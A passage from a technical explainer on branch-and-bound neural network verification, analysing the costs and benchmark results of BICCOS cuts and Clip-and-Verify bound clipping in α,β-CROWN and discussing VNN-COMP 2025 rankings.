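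Zhou and colleagues call BICCOS's slowdown negligible on instances that take only a few seconds to verify. They also note that comparisons usually count the instances verified within a time limit. A few extra seconds on an easy property don't lower that count, but if the limit is short, the search may end before the cuts have saved any time. Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation that the benefit of the cuts may depend on the network's structure and complexity, but they do not say which networks benefit least.

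### What the average node counts conceal

The published node counts average over different instances for each method (Section 7). CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, with 200 images, shows the largest reduction in subproblems:

| | β-CROWN | MIP cuts | BICCOS, automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images verified | 91 | 97 | 98 |
| Average subproblems | 63,810 | 28,559 | 9,903 |
| Average cuts | 0 | 353 | 507 |
| Average time | 5.17 s | 4.78 s | 4.26 s |

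Automatic BICCOS averaged 84% fewer subproblems than β-CROWN but only 18% less time. The time average also includes images that needed no branching, and the cuts themselves add computation.

The saving still appears to be real. Multiplying the average time by the number of verified images gives about 470 seconds for β-CROWN and 417 for BICCOS, so BICCOS verified seven more images in less total time. If its 98 images include β-CROWN's 91, it must have verified at least some of those 91 faster.

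On CNN-A-Mix-4, the base version of BICCOS instead averaged about 17 times as many subproblems as β-CROWN. Section 7 suggested that a few additional hard images could explain this, and the times are consistent with that explanation. β-CROWN verified 102 images in an average of 0.80 seconds, and BICCOS verified 110 in an average of 6.97 seconds. If the 102 shared images took the same time with both methods, the other eight took an average of about 86 seconds, well within the 200-second limit. The averages could therefore be higher even if the cuts slowed down no image, but only results for individual images could confirm this.

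Fairer comparisons would report the nodes and time for the instances that both methods verified, and count the remaining instances separately.

### Limiting the cost

A verifier can reduce these costs in several ways.

All subproblems in a batch can use the same cut matrices (Section 5), but each subproblem then processes every cut, including those that its own splits have already satisfied.

A cut found near the end of the search can help with only the few nodes that remain. BICCOS limits shortening to 40 iterations, however long the search runs. MIP solvers limit their rounds of cuts for similar reasons (Section 4).

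**Deleting cuts.** A verifier can drop a cut whose multiplier stays at 0 in most subproblems, or a longer cut implied by a shorter one it already has. Deleting a cut is always sound, because removing a constraint can only loosen the relaxation, so its lower bound remains valid. This holds even if the verifier used the deleted cut to infer others, since those inferences remain correct. However, the deleted cut might have become useful after further splits.

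**Adding only violated cuts.** If the list of inferred cuts is long, a verifier could give multipliers only to the cuts that the current solution violates, as the Active Set solver does (Section 2). However, finding the violated cuts also takes time.

The automatic mode of BICCOS (Section 6) chooses which cuts to use based on network size. It averaged 146 cuts on CIFAR-100 and 5,718 on oval21, and nearly all of the oval21 cuts probably came from the solver.

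### Clip-and-Verify

A verifier can use a constraint once to tighten the bounds l and u, instead of carrying it through the whole search. The tightened bounds need no additional multipliers. Clip-and-Verify (Zhou et al., NeurIPS 2025) does this with linear input constraints that bound propagation has already produced.

One source of constraints is the bound on f itself. In the example, the root's backward pass gives f ≥ 0.5 − x1. This proves the property for every input with x1 ≤ 0.5, so the verifier only has to examine the rest of the box, where x1 lies between 0.5 and 1. There both pre-activations range over [−0.5, 2] instead of [−2, 2], and the upper lines become h ≤ 0.8·a + 0.4. Their sum gives

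f ≥ 1.7 − 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.1,

which completes the proof without splitting a neuron. As with an inferred cut, the new l and u hold only where a counterexample could still exist.

When Clip-and-Verify splits the input box instead of the neurons, it uses this constraint. It splits first and then clips each half with the bound inherited from the parent, which often removes more than clipping the parent before the split would.

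Each neuron split provides a constraint. If a first-layer neuron is split to active, the constraint a ≥ 0 on its pre-activation a is already linear in the inputs. For a deeper neuron, bound propagation gives a linear upper bound on a in terms of the inputs, and this bound must be at least 0 wherever a ≥ 0.

The method has two ways to apply a constraint:

- **Relaxed clipping** finds the smallest box that contains the remaining inputs, then recomputes l and u over that box from linear bounds it has already stored. For one constraint, the new box takes a number of operations proportional to the number of inputs.
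- **Complete clipping** keeps the constraint itself and bounds each chosen neuron subject to it, using the breakpoint search from Section 3. For n inputs and one constraint, this takes on the order of n·log n operations per neuron.

Fixing neuron 1 as inactive gives x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which removes half of the input box. The smallest box around the remaining half is still the original one, so relaxed clipping gains nothing. Complete clipping can use the constraint directly to tighten the bound on another neuron with a = 2·x1 + x2, whose upper bound over the box is 3. It can write a as x1 + (x1 + x2), which is at most 1 under the constraint.

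Both methods are much faster than the alternatives. Recomputing l and u from stored bounds takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem on the network from Section 1 where a full recomputation takes 10 seconds. For complete clipping, a round took 0.0028 seconds with Zhou and colleagues' GPU procedure and 2.47 seconds with Gurobi limited to 10 simplex iterations, with similar accuracy. Complete clipping can still be slow when many neurons are unstable, so the verifier applies it only to those with the highest BaBSR scores. The others benefit only from relaxed clipping.

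On three benchmarks that split the input box, the results were:

| Benchmark | Clipping | Subproblems | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 million | 115 s |
| lsnc | relaxed | 66.4 million | 98 s |
| lsnc | complete | 5.3 million | 84 s |
| acasxu | none | 7.2 million | 281 s |
| acasxu | relaxed | 2.6 million | 150 s |
| acasxu | complete | 1.5 million | 169 s |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 million | 1,581 s |
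| nn4sys | relaxed | 2.3 million | 1,166 s |
| nn4sys | complete | 2.1 million | 2,846 s |

The relaxed version here clips after splitting. The paper marks the times without clipping the same way it marks 2024 competition results elsewhere, so they may come from different hardware. It is safer to compare the two clipping methods with each other than with those times.

On lsnc, complete clipping took about 11 times as long per subproblem as relaxed clipping but needed only one-twelfth as many subproblems, so it was slightly faster overall. On nn4sys, it took 2.6 times as long per subproblem and reduced the number of subproblems by only 7%, so it had the longest running time even though its tree was the smallest.

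The largest gains came on harder control problems. α,β-CROWN without clipping could not verify the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor within the three-day limit. Relaxed clipping verified it in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On a version of the problem with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

Clipping can also be combined with cuts. When the search splits neurons, the numbers of verified properties were:

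| Benchmark | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Clipping with β-CROWN | Clipping with BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 |

Clipping alone verified more properties than BICCOS alone on the two large benchmarks, but fewer on oval22. Combining the two gave the best results on all four benchmarks, so clipping does not make the cuts redundant.

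These runs also change how BICCOS compares with β-CROWN on running time. In the 2024 experiments, BICCOS averaged 13.9 seconds on TinyImageNet and β-CROWN averaged 28.9, even though the average numbers of subproblems were almost equal. Cuts make each subproblem slower, so they are unlikely to explain that gap. In the 2025 runs, which used the same hardware for both methods, BICCOS was slightly slower than β-CROWN, averaging 9.7 seconds against 8.7 on TinyImageNet and 8.8 against 8.2 on CIFAR-100. BICCOS verified two more properties than β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, down from six more in 2024, and three more on TinyImageNet, down from five. The 2025 paper does not discuss why its results differ from those of 2024.

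### Defaults and competition results

α,β-CROWN includes all of these methods, but it does not use all of them on every problem. According to Zhou and colleagues, the automatic mode is the default once a user enables BICCOS, which implies that BICCOS itself is optional. The competition entry is not a guide to the defaults either, because teams can choose their tools' parameters before the organisers publish the final test sets.

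*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks α,β-CROWN first among seven tools. The verifier's developers list GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among its methods and describe Clip-and-Verify as new that year. They say it also uses a MIP solver with tight bounds from α-CROWN for smaller networks. The verifier came first again in 2026 (Section 1).

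The 2025 rules favoured methods with a large fixed overhead. Any correct answer within the time limit earned 10 points, whereas earlier editions had given a bonus for speed. The tool could also run on a machine with both a GPU and 32 virtual CPU cores, so running a MIP solver alongside the GPU lost points only if it delayed an answer past the limit.

Neither win shows how much cuts helped, because the competition compares whole verifiers, which also differ in their branching rules, GPU code and tuning. In 2025, finding a counterexample also earned as many points as a proof. NeuralSAT, which learns conflict clauses, came second that year without tuning its parameters for each benchmark, but its placing does not show how much the clauses contributed.
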